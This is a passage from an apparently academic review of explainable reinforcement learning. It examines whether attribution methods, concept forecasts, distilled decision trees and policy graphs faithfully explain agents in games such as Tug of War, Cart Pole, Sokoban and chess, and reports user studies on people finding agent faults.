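A saliency map leaves people to guess why a patch of the screen matters. The ESP model removes some of this guesswork because the agent computes its Q-values from named forecasts. Each forecast's contribution to the gap between two actions' Q-values can be calculated, and the contributions add up exactly to that gap. Lin and colleagues say that such sound explanations can be viewed as certificates for the agent's preferences. A total above zero does show that the agent rates the first action higher. But people who ask for a reason usually want to know what caused the preference, and an exact total doesn't guarantee that the explanation identifies the cause.

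### One gap, many ways to divide it

In the earlier example, the Q-value was the product of two forecasts, x₁ × x₂. Action A had forecasts of 3 and 2, and action B had 1 and 4. Integrated gradients moves both forecasts from B's values to A's at the same time, but it could also finish changing one before starting on the other:

| Route from B to A | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
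| Both together, in a straight line | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| x₁ first | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| x₂ first | +4 | −2 | +2 |

The total is always right for the same reason that a walker gains the same height by any route between two points on a hillside. The route does change how much of that height the walker gains while heading east.

In this example, x₁ favours A on every route. But some forecasts can be negative, such as a forecast change in speed. Suppose A has forecasts of 1 and 1, and B has 0 and −1, so their Q-values are 1 and 0. Changing x₁ first gives x₁ a share of −1 and x₂ a share of +2. Changing x₂ first gives them +1 and 0, and the straight line gives them 0 and +1. So x₁ is a drawback on the first route, the whole reason for the preference on the second, and irrelevant on the third. The minimal sufficient explanation also depends on the route. It contains only x₁ if x₂ changes first, and only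 x₂ on the other two routes.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defended the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that respects symmetry. Symmetry means that if two inputs play interchangeable roles in a network and have equal values at both ends of the path, they should get equal shares. But Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, constructed other paths that respect symmetry. These are straight when the two inputs have equal values at both ends, and curved otherwise. In the first example, x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, but x₁ goes from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 4 to 2, so symmetry doesn't rule out any path. Lerma and Lucas still see no reason to give up the straight line, because it is simple.

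Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give a stronger argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They also require that shares don't depend on units, so a temperature gets the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Each forecast can then be rescaled so that B's value is 0 and A's is 1. All the forecasts now have equal values at both ends, so symmetry applies to every pair, and the forecasts have to move together in a straight line.

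This rules out other single paths on which no input reverses direction, but not averages over several paths. Shapley values are such an average, taken over every order in which the inputs could change one at a time. They give the same shares as the straight line for x₁ × x₂, but not for the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which is the smaller one all along the line. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

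Their original paper also claimed that only path methods could meet a short list of basic conditions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this was false. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing costs. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost, but a network's output can fall as an input rises. They repaired the result by adding the condition that no input may get a negative share if the output never falls on the way from the baseline. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any one method is best for every purpose.

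Shares that add up exactly can still include large ones that cancel out. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. For some points, integrated gradients gave one coordinate a large positive share and the other a large negative one, although the network treated these points almost exactly like their neighbours. Salek and Enguehard propose a curved path that avoids steep regions, and they want the sizes of the shares, ignoring signs, to add up to the gap. By this standard, shares of +6 and −4 are suspicious because their sizes add up to 10 when the gap is 2.

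That standard doesn't suit choices between actions, which often involve trade-offs. If an agent simply adds its forecasts, and action A is 5 better on safety and 4 worse on fuel than the alternative, every path gives +5 for safety and −4 for fuel. Salek and Enguehard say their path always meets the condition, but no path can meet it here. A good explanation should show that A is worse on fuel.

### Shares are not effects

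A more direct way to test what x₁ contributed in an ESP agent is to put B's value of x₁ into A's forecasts and recompute the Q-value. In the first example, A's Q-value falls from 6 to 2, which is below B's 4, so the preference reverses. Replacing x₂ instead raises A's Q-value to 12. The effects of A's own values are therefore +4 for x₁ and −6 for x₂. Both are correct, but they add up to −2, while the actual gap is +2. When forecasts interact like this, no set of shares can match these effects and also add up to the gap.

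Integrated gradients does worse in the second example. It gives x₁ a share of zero, even though replacing A's x₁ with B's lowers A's Q-value to 0 and removes the preference. Bilodeau and colleagues warn against treating a zero share as proof of no effect. They cite a study of clinical trials that did this, inferring from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's survival results.

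ESP explanations do avoid one common source of disagreement, the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that this choice can change how credit is divided. For x₁ × x₂ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients gives each input half the credit if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives x₂ all of it if the baseline is (1, 0). They call this "disagreement without error", because the two results are answers to different questions. For an image, the baseline could be a black, blurred or average image, and there is often no obvious choice. When someone asks why an agent prefers A to B, they have already chosen B as the baseline.

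### The account stops at the forecasts

Even with perfect shares, an ESP explanation covers only the step from forecasts to preference. It can show that an agent chose A because it forecast less damage to its base, but not what in the agent's input led to that forecast.

Because of this gap, an explanation could leave out a shortcut the agent uses. For example, an ESP agent for Pong might predict how often it will miss the ball from the opponent's paddle. Its explanation, "fewer missed balls", would be sound, and the prediction would be accurate in ordinary games, but the explanation wouldn't mention the paddle.

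Soundness doesn't make the forecasts accurate either. As with belief maps, the sums can match a mistaken Q-value exactly.

Outside methods could supply part of the missing step. Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a prediction of reward among the features an agent observes, and the same calculation could divide a forecast of damage. But when features are correlated, the shares depend on how the method fills in missing features, as in the self-driving car example. Beechey and colleagues note that earlier work on reinforcement learning used the standard SHAP software, which assumes that features are independent. When they are correlated, the software may test the agent on states that could never occur.

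*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a drawback of each way to fill in the hidden features. If the method ignores the visible features, a developer could get a desired explanation by changing only how the network responds to unrealistic inputs, without affecting its normal behavior. If the method fills in the hidden features realistically, the results violate natural conditions on how to share credit among features.

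Correlations among the forecasts cause a different problem. Suppose an agent forecasts the number of surviving soldiers and the damage they will do, and in training the two numbers, suitably scaled, are always equal. A combining function could use only the first, only the second or the average of both. All three versions would have the same Q-values and make the same choices, but their explanations would attribute those choices to different forecasts. Each explanation could accurately describe its own network, but it wouldn't show that a forecast it left out is irrelevant to the game, or that an agent trained again would rely on the same forecast.

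### Forecasts that carry more than their names

Concept leakage occurs when a named part carries information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models that classify images. These models usually predict an image's label from soft concepts, which are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A probability can carry more information than a "yes". For example, if the model gives "has wings" a probability of 0.83 for birds and 0.91 for aeroplanes, the next stage can use the difference to distinguish them, even though both have wings.

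*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the extra information with a formula:

Leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ the soft concepts. H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, so leakage is how much the soft concepts reduce that uncertainty once the yes-or-no concepts are known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts it as leakage when one concept's score carries information about another concept.

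*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an experiment in which a model accurately predicted the labels of handwritten digits from concepts that should have carried almost no information about them. According to the paper, the concept scores compress the image into a few numbers that preserve some of its structure. The next stage of the model can use that structure regardless of what the scores are called.

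Newer tests show that the amount of leakage depends on the model's design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two such tests. One shuffles the concepts, which should reduce a model that relies on their meaning to chance accuracy (10% with ten classes). The other replaces the model's predicted concepts with the true ones, which should help a model that uses their meaning and harm one that relies on other information in the scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an older one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final stage read the class from continuous concept scores.

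According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), switching to yes-or-no concepts may not fully solve the problem. ESP agents cannot make this switch because their forecasts are continuous by nature.

The main defense of the ESP model is that it trains its forecasts separately from the decision. This means training no longer rewards leakage, but the digit experiment suggests that isn't enough to prevent it. Researchers have also found leakage in models that learn their concepts first and their labels afterwards. The concept scores still contained extra information, and the later stage learned to use it.

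A better reply is that ESP forecasts have exact numerical targets. If a forecast equals the true expected damage, only that quantity is in it, so only errors can carry other information. Lin and colleagues found small average errors, which limits how much other information the forecasts can carry. But the network that combines the forecasts can react strongly to small differences, so a small error can still have a large effect on the choice.

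Leakage would also weaken the test that swaps one action's forecast for another's, because the swap would replace the hidden information along with the named quantity. Almudévar and colleagues say that leakage causes this loss of control as well as a loss of interpretability.

### A readable copy is a different agent

Some researchers make an opaque agent readable by training a decision tree to copy it. The path the tree follows through its tests is an exact account of the tree's choice. Whether that account also applies to the original agent depends on how well the tree copies it.

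A standard method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. It runs the network, records its action in each state and fits a tree to the records. A tree trained only on these records would do badly after its first mistake, which could take it into states the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the tree as well, records what the network would do in the states the tree reaches and fits a new tree to all the records. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

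VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake could be costly:

weight(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

If the network rates its two actions at 10 and 9.9, the state has a weight of 0.1. If it rates them at 10 and −90, the weight is 100. A small tree will therefore copy the network where the choice matters most and may ignore near ties. This is sensible for a tree that has to play well, but if the tree gets a near tie wrong, its explanation will be for an action the network wouldn't have taken.

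The concept-bottleneck agents of Delfosse and colleagues are trees made with VIPER from small networks. When the researchers removed ready-made relations, such as the distance between two objects, the trees' scores fell in six of the nine games, while the networks' scores fell noticeably in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time can't easily do so. A tree and a network can therefore play equally well while needing different information, which would matter if someone used the tree to explain the network.

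Another kind of copy, the policy graph, records what an agent usually does in each type of situation. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, built such graphs for Cart Pole agents. They described each state with ten conditions, such as "pole falling left" or "cart moving right", and watched each agent for 2,000 games. The graph stores how often the agent pushed left or right under each combination of conditions, and what happened next. Researchers can then use it to answer questions to the agent such as "What will you do when the pole is falling left?"

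Earlier researchers had checked such answers against explanations written by experts. Climent and colleagues let the graph play, always choosing the agent's most common action. It often dropped the pole or ran off the track. The ten conditions had no way to describe a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving, which the agents had apparently learned to recognize. After the researchers added two conditions for this, the graphs did almost as well as the networks. The table shows how often each player kept the pole up for all 200 steps:

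| How each push was chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| By the network | 78.65% |
| By the policy graph | 78.16% |
| By the network or the graph, at random | 72.95% |
| By the network or pure chance, at random | 5.54% |
| By pure chance | 0% |

Mixing the graph's pushes with the network's did little harm, so the two strategies are compatible. But they were not the same, since when both played the same starting situations, the correlation was only 0.26 between their average cart movements and 0.55 for the pole. After short training, the graphs had success rates above 80%, while the networks stayed below 80%. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graphs explain the agents' general strategy but may not explain each decision.

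The low correlation may exaggerate the difference, because one different push early in a game can change everything that follows. Comparing the two players' choices in identical states would be fairer. By that measure, copies vary widely in quality. The trees in *Distal Explanations* imitated their agents much more closely in StarCraft than in Lunar Lander.

Recent evaluations tend to measure how simple a copy of a network is and how well it plays. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) copies networks into programs and uses the programs' running time and memory as substitutes for human ratings of interpretability. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from copied trees step by step, so people can see which cuts change a tree's logic or performance. These measures help people choose a copy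 to use in place of the network, but they don't show whether the copy's reasons also drive the network's decisions. A simpler copy can also easily be less accurate.

### Experiments that could settle these questions

To test whether the choice of path matters in practice, researchers could run an ESP agent's combining network on every mixture of two actions' forecasts. The Tug of War agent with 17 forecasts would need 2¹⁷, or 131,072, runs per comparison, which is manageable for a small network. The results would show which groups of forecasts reverse the preference when they change. The researchers would need to exclude impossible mixtures, such as one where each of two bases is certain to be the weakest. If the minimal sufficient explanations from different paths usually included the decisive forecasts, the choice of path would matter little.

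To find what a forecast is based on, researchers have to change the game. In Tug of War, they could remove the soldiers approaching one base, record the new damage forecast, and simulate the altered game many times to find the true expected damage. If the true expected damage fell but the forecast didn't, the agent must have based its forecast on something else. Soldiers and the buildings that produce them are correlated cues, so researchers could separate their effects by removing each while leaving the other in place.

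One could test for leakage by replacing the agent's forecasts with averages from simulation. If its choices stayed the same, the named quantities would be enough to explain them. If its play got worse, the combining network might depend on information hidden in the forecasts, or it might only have adapted to harmless errors in them. Retraining the combining network on the simulated values would help distinguish these cases. If the retrained agent still played worse, the original forecasts probably contained useful information that their names didn't describe.

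Researchers could compare the actions of a readable copy, such as a decision tree, with the network's actions in the same states, including altered ones, and report near ties separately. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the network uses the tree's tests. To show that, they would need to find a quantity the tree uses, such as the distance between two paddles, in the network's internal activity. They could then change it there and see whether the network switches to the action the tree predicts.

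## What explanations showed about good and bad reasoning in control tasks and strategy games

Lin and colleagues worked through ESP explanations for individual decisions in Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War. The calculation shows how much each forecast raised or lowered the agent's preference. The researchers also suggested why the agent made a forecast or gave it so much weight, but the calculation doesn't show these reasons, and the researchers tested few of them.

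### Two control tasks

The Lunar Lander agent can fire its main, left or right engine, or do nothing. In one case, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent rated the main engine highest, with the right engine close behind and the other two options far lower. The main engine's advantage over the left engine came mostly from the forecasts for velocity and safe landing, and the landing forecast alone outweighed all the drawbacks. When the main engine was compared with doing nothing, the velocity forecast alone outweighed them.

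Lin and colleagues explain that the left engine would speed up the rotation and put the landing at risk. This is physically sensible, but the agent also forecast tilt, and tilt was not one of the main contributions. The rotation may still lower the landing forecast. Testing this would require stopping the rotation in the simulator and checking whether the two actions' landing forecasts move closer together.

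It is easy to find a reason for almost any contribution. In one case from the paper's appendix, the craft already had one leg on the ground and would land safely whatever the agent did. The agent preferred firing the left engine to doing nothing, although the landing forecast counted against this choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that the negative contribution may be arbitrary, or that doing nothing would land the craft sooner, and the number is consistent with both explanations.

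The Cart Pole example is closer to an experiment. The cart was near the right edge of its track and moving right, with the pole almost upright. The agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then reversed the sign of every number describing the state, which put the cart near the left edge, moving left. The agent pushed left again, towards the edge, and this time its forecast of the pole's angle decided the choice.

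Cart Pole is symmetrical, so if pushing left is better in the original state, pushing right must be better in its mirror image. Unless both pushes are equally good, the agent's two choices alone prove that it made a mistake. The explanation helps locate the mistake by showing that the left boundary had too little influence on the agent's decision. The agent may have failed to forecast the danger, or it may have forecast the danger but given it little weight. Simulating the game from the mirrored state would help distinguish these two causes.

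Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent has not learned how important the left boundary is, "presumably" because it rarely encountered such situations in training. They don't report counting those situations, or training the agent further on the left side to see whether the fault disappeared.

In another Cart Pole state, the explanation shows a reasonable trade-off. The pole was leaning dangerously to the left, and the agent pushed left to reduce the time the pole would spend at that angle. Pushing right would have done more to keep the cart away from the left boundary and limit its leftward speed, but these advantages were smaller.

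### The rules of Tug of War

In Tug of War, each player tries to destroy one of the opponent's two bases. Before each wave, players buy buildings in the top or bottom lane, and each building produces one soldier per wave for the rest of the game. The soldiers march down their lane, fight the enemies they meet and attack the base at the end. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines.

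Players pay with minerals, which they receive before each wave and can save. They can also buy up to three expensive pylons, which increase their income. Once a wave starts, each player sees what the other has bought, but not how many minerals the other has left.

### Four purchases

Lin and colleagues compare the agent's purchase with one alternative in each of four situations. The first three involve the agent with 17 forecasts and the last the agent with 131:

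| Situation | Agent's purchase | Alternative | Forecast that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few marines against immortals | 4 marine and 1 baneling buildings, top | 10 marine and 1 baneling buildings, bottom | Immortals' damage to its top base |
| Large attack on its bottom base | 1 baneling building, bottom | 2 marine and 4 baneling buildings, bottom | Its banelings' damage in the top lane |
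| Its top base at 35% health | 2 baneling buildings, bottom | 1 immortal building, top | Its banelings' damage in the bottom lane |
| Enemy ahead in the bottom lane | 8 marine buildings, bottom | 5 baneling buildings, bottom | Immortals' damage to its bottom base |

The purchase against the immortals was a sound defence. The agent forecast that its top base would take almost no damage from them if it bought buildings in the top lane, and about 80% damage if it spent its minerals in the bottom lane. The forecast makes sense because marines beat immortals. The two purchases differ in both lane and size, so comparing them explains why the agent defended the top lane but not why it chose that mix of soldiers. Explaining the mix would require a comparison with other top-lane purchases.

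The agent lost a game in which its bottom base came under a large attack. It had 1,500 minerals, enough for a proper defence, but bought only one baneling building. The forecasts showed that a larger purchase would protect the bottom base better, but the damage the agent expected its banelings to do in the top lane outweighed this advantage.

Lin and colleagues write that the agent was "planning" (their quotation marks) to save its minerals for more baneling buildings at the top. This reading is reasonable because each forecast assumes that the agent will keep following its own policy, including in its later purchases. But a forecast of more damage doesn't show which purchases it is based on, and it could also be too high. They don't report whether the agent later bought those buildings.

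When they looked into why the agent misjudged the attack, they found that it had never lost to such an attack by the opponent it trained against. This makes inexperience a likely cause, as they point out. A direct test would be to train the agent against opponents that attack this way and then give it the same decision again. They recommend more varied opponents but report no such test.

The agent also lost the game in which its top base was at 35% health, again to an opponent it had not met in training. It predicted that an immortal building at the top would reduce the damage there, but it expected to gain more by attacking the enemy's bottom base. Its top base was destroyed two waves later. Lin and colleagues also write that the agent spent all its money defending the top lane, which contradicts the purchase they list. They blame the loss on overfitting to the training opponent, but this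 time they describe no further analysis and do not report replaying the game with the immortal building instead. One building produces only one immortal per wave, so it might not have saved the base.

A reader can check some of the agent's 131 forecasts against others. In one game, which the agent won against its usual opponent, its marines faced enemy immortals in the bottom lane. The agent forecast that buying banelings would lead to a higher future income, and also that it would make the game more likely to last the full 40 waves. A longer game brings in more income whoever is winning, so the higher income forecast doesn't necessarily mean that banelings were a good purchase.

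The forecasts for this decision also fit the rules about which soldiers beat which. The agent expected to do more damage to immortals if it bought marines, and more damage to marines if it bought banelings. Lin and colleagues say this confirms that the agent understands how the soldiers interact, but one comparison is weak evidence for such a general claim. A better test would be to replace the enemy's immortals with marines and check whether the agent switches to banelings.

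Some flaws can be proved from the game's rules, without an experiment. A different Tug of War agent, described in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, chooses its purchases by searching through predicted game states two waves ahead. It predicted that a badly damaged base would recover some of its health, which is impossible. It also predicted different numbers of marines in the bottom lane depending on what the players bought in the top lane. The researchers suggest more training on both points. These predictions are certainly wrong, but that doesn't show that they made the agent lose a game. To test their effect, someone would have to correct a prediction, run the search again and see whether the purchase changed.

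### Looking for a plan inside a Sokoban agent

A list of forecasts can't show whether an agent is planning, because that depends on what its network does before it reaches a decision. Researchers have tested for planning directly in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

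The agents use a recurrent network called DRC, which processes each position several times before it acts. It has no built-in model of the game, but it solves more puzzles when it gets extra time at the start. This looks like planning but could also come from complicated learned habits. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

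To find plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the raw puzzle, so the network's activity must contain information about future moves that is hard to extract from the puzzle. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps.

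The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples, such as one in which the arrows first followed a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked.

The strongest evidence is for the plans' influence on behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the network's activity *g* at chosen squares by adding the direction *w* that a probe had learned for a particular prediction:

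g′ = g + w

On the short route they added the direction for "never", and at the start of the long route they added an arrow pointing along it. The edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes. The table gives the range of success rates across the network's three layers:

| Aim of the edit | Trained probes | Untrained probes |
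|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce complete alternative solutions this often, so the routes evidently guide the agent. But the levels were specially designed, and most were easy.

### Predicting a move and causing it

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on hard levels. Their probe for box movements scored 86 out of 100 for prediction, and editing the activity it read changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. Their probe for the agent's own steps scored 72 for prediction, but editing changed the action as intended only 7% of the time. A high prediction score was therefore not enough to show that the agent used what a probe had found.

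At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in circles. The box routes changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the agent is gaining time to work out its plan, even though it looks indecisive. In a further test, the researchers trained an agent that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. It spent more of its waiting time standing still, but waited about as long in total.

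A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), identified where the network stores its plan. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, called "path channels", a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

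Editing the channels for the agent's own steps redirected the agent in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier probe on the same measure. The researchers conclude that the probes had also used channels that only correlated with the plan.

The researchers could also trace how the plan develops. The network's weights extend a route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. The 2024 paper had found no mechanism for choosing between simultaneous plans.

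The agent takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The first route to connect is usually the shorter one, and the agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so an observer would say that it takes the shorter route to lose fewer points. That explanation would pass most simulation tests, but it doesn't describe how the agent chooses, because the path channels don't record a route's length or the points lost along it.

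This is unusually detailed evidence about a single network, and the main findings held up in four others that the researchers trained separately. However, the network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and the game's grid makes the network's channels easy to interpret.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test because the network is larger and the game is more complex. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines the network with a search through possible moves. They switched off the search and tested whether the network looks ahead by itself, using 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not.

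The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could use activation patching. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, to change the network's top move. They then ran the network on both versions, copied one square's activity from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the correct move became.

Suppose the best line is a knight move, the opponent's reply and then a rook move. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should already affect its choice of the knight move. Patching that square in the tenth of 15 layers did have a large effect, on average equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had much smaller effects.

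Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting it between those two squares alone had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

These results apply to difficult positions that the network solves, and they concern a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended them to longer and alternative lines. The network processed information up to the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, which seems to be near its limit. Disrupting the squares involved in one good line often led it to choose another, as one would expect if it considers both. The effects varied widely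 with the type of position, so evidence of look-ahead in one puzzle doesn't guarantee it in another.

### When the plan is there but doesn't decide the move

A network can find the correct move and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out which move the same chess network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Many of the correct moves were sacrifices, which the network replaced with quiet moves.

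They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and got similar results, so the network's look-ahead was still working. Its late layers, however, increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers edited the activity in a late layer to reduce the emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. It would therefore have been wrong to blame most of these failures on the network not looking far enough ahead.

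The edit may do more than remove excess caution, though. On a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, but it failed 129 that it had solved before the edit. Making the network more aggressive probably helps with puzzles in general, because the winning move is often a sacrifice.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar fault in a newer Leela network. In one position, White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers broke the network's activity into simpler features and removed them one at a time to see what influenced each move. They traced the checkmate's low probability to too much weight on defence around a pawn, and they present this as a possible mechanism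 behind the network's blind spots.

Researchers have also found that a probe can read a language model's future output from internal activity that doesn't affect that output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching at line breaks to look for activity that does affect it, and found such activity in only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B.

These methods could also test whether the Tug of War agent was saving its minerals for the top lane. Researchers could train a probe on its forecasting network to predict its next few purchases. If the probe predicted baneling buildings at the top, they could edit the network's activity to remove that prediction and see whether the agent spent its 1,500 minerals defending the bottom instead. If it did, and random edits of the same size had no such effect, that would support the claim that the agent was planning to save. If it still bought a single building,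 the result would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have picked up information that the agent doesn't use.

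## Whether people can use explanations to find an agent's faults

Most people who have to judge an agent can't probe or edit its network, so they can rely only on its behaviour and any explanation that comes with it. Experiments with people show how much correct explanations help and whether incorrect ones can help too.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent control a tank that had to attack one of four surrounding objects each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. It had a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward.

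One group saw these values as bars for each possible attack. Another saw saliency maps of the objects and properties that affected the values most. A third group saw both explanations, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanations, if any. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

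People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Across all the groups, the effect of reward bars was significant, and the effect of saliency maps was just short of significant.

Eight participants noticed a fault that did not show in the agent's play. The agent often predicted large penalties for harming allies even for attacks on enemies, although it never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. As with drSARSA in Cliffworld, its values accounted for exploratory moves, here random attacks on allies. All eight had seen the reward bars, which were shown to only about half of the people in the study. This is good evidence that the bars exposed the fault, but roughly seven in eight people who saw them did not mention it.

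The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next attack. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At one of these decisions, people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

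At another decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got this wrong, but some people who had seen both the bars and the maps got it right, apparently because the maps had taught them how much the agent's own health mattered.

### Faults in an exact explanation

Researchers at the same university then studied an agent that plays Tug of War and chooses its purchases by searching a tree of predicted game states. The tree is the calculation that produces the choice, so it is about as faithful as an explanation can be.

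*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison with 22 students who knew strategy games but not AI. Eleven saw the tree, and eleven saw a similar display for an agent that does not predict future states. The students who saw the tree used the explanation in 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning, and the other group did so in 20. Nine of the 48 remarks and four of the 20 reported a fault or said the explanation was confusing. These counts measure how much the students used the explanations, not how often the students were right.

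Dodge and colleagues realized that participants had to invent a way of examining the agent while also trying to understand it. So they adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to discuss what happened in an exercise and why. In their version, people say what they think should happen, describe what the agent did, suggest why, and write down what they learned. In early trials by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the review helped them organize their thoughts, and they used the trees to show that some of the agent's predictions were false.

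*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the review on 65 strategy-game players with no AI training. All of them saw the same trees, and 33 also followed the review. The participants looked for ten faults at two decisions in a game that the agent lost. In one fault, the agent estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% after one purchase and 0.1% after a nearly identical one. The faults were the agent's own, but the researchers exaggerated some that pilot participants had rarely found.

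| Average per person | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

On average, people using the review found about three times as large a share of the faults as people without it. Khanna and colleagues write that they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The review group also spent longer on the task, could label the faults, and had to finish one branch of the tree before starting another. The study doesn't show which of these differences helped.

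Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the faults. They might have found more with longer sessions or a definition of a fault, which the researchers deliberately withheld. But the researchers had also made the search easier by cutting the trees down to parts with known faults. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* reports that AI experts found faults in such trees, including some that did not affect the agent's choice of action. It also warns that the trees may be too large to inspect without a set procedure.

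People can also investigate an agent by choosing which clips of its behavior to watch. In *ASQ-IT* (2023), 13 people with some training in AI looked for faults that researchers had planted in driving agents. The ASQ-IT tool lets users search for video clips by specifying how they should start and end. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes one participant who suspected that the fault appeared when the agent was above another car on the screen, and who tested this by searching for clips that began that way in different lanes.

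### Working out what an agent is trying to do

Septon and colleagues tested whether people could rank an agent's priorities. In one experiment, 127 people judged driving agents, and in another, 159 judged Ms. Pac-Man agents. The researchers had trained the agents with different weights on rewards such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants compared two rewards at a time and said which one the agent prioritized.

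Some participants saw moments where the choice of action made a large difference to the Q-value, selected by a program called HIGHLIGHTS. Others saw moments picked at random. Within each group, some watched short videos and others saw still images with reward bars.

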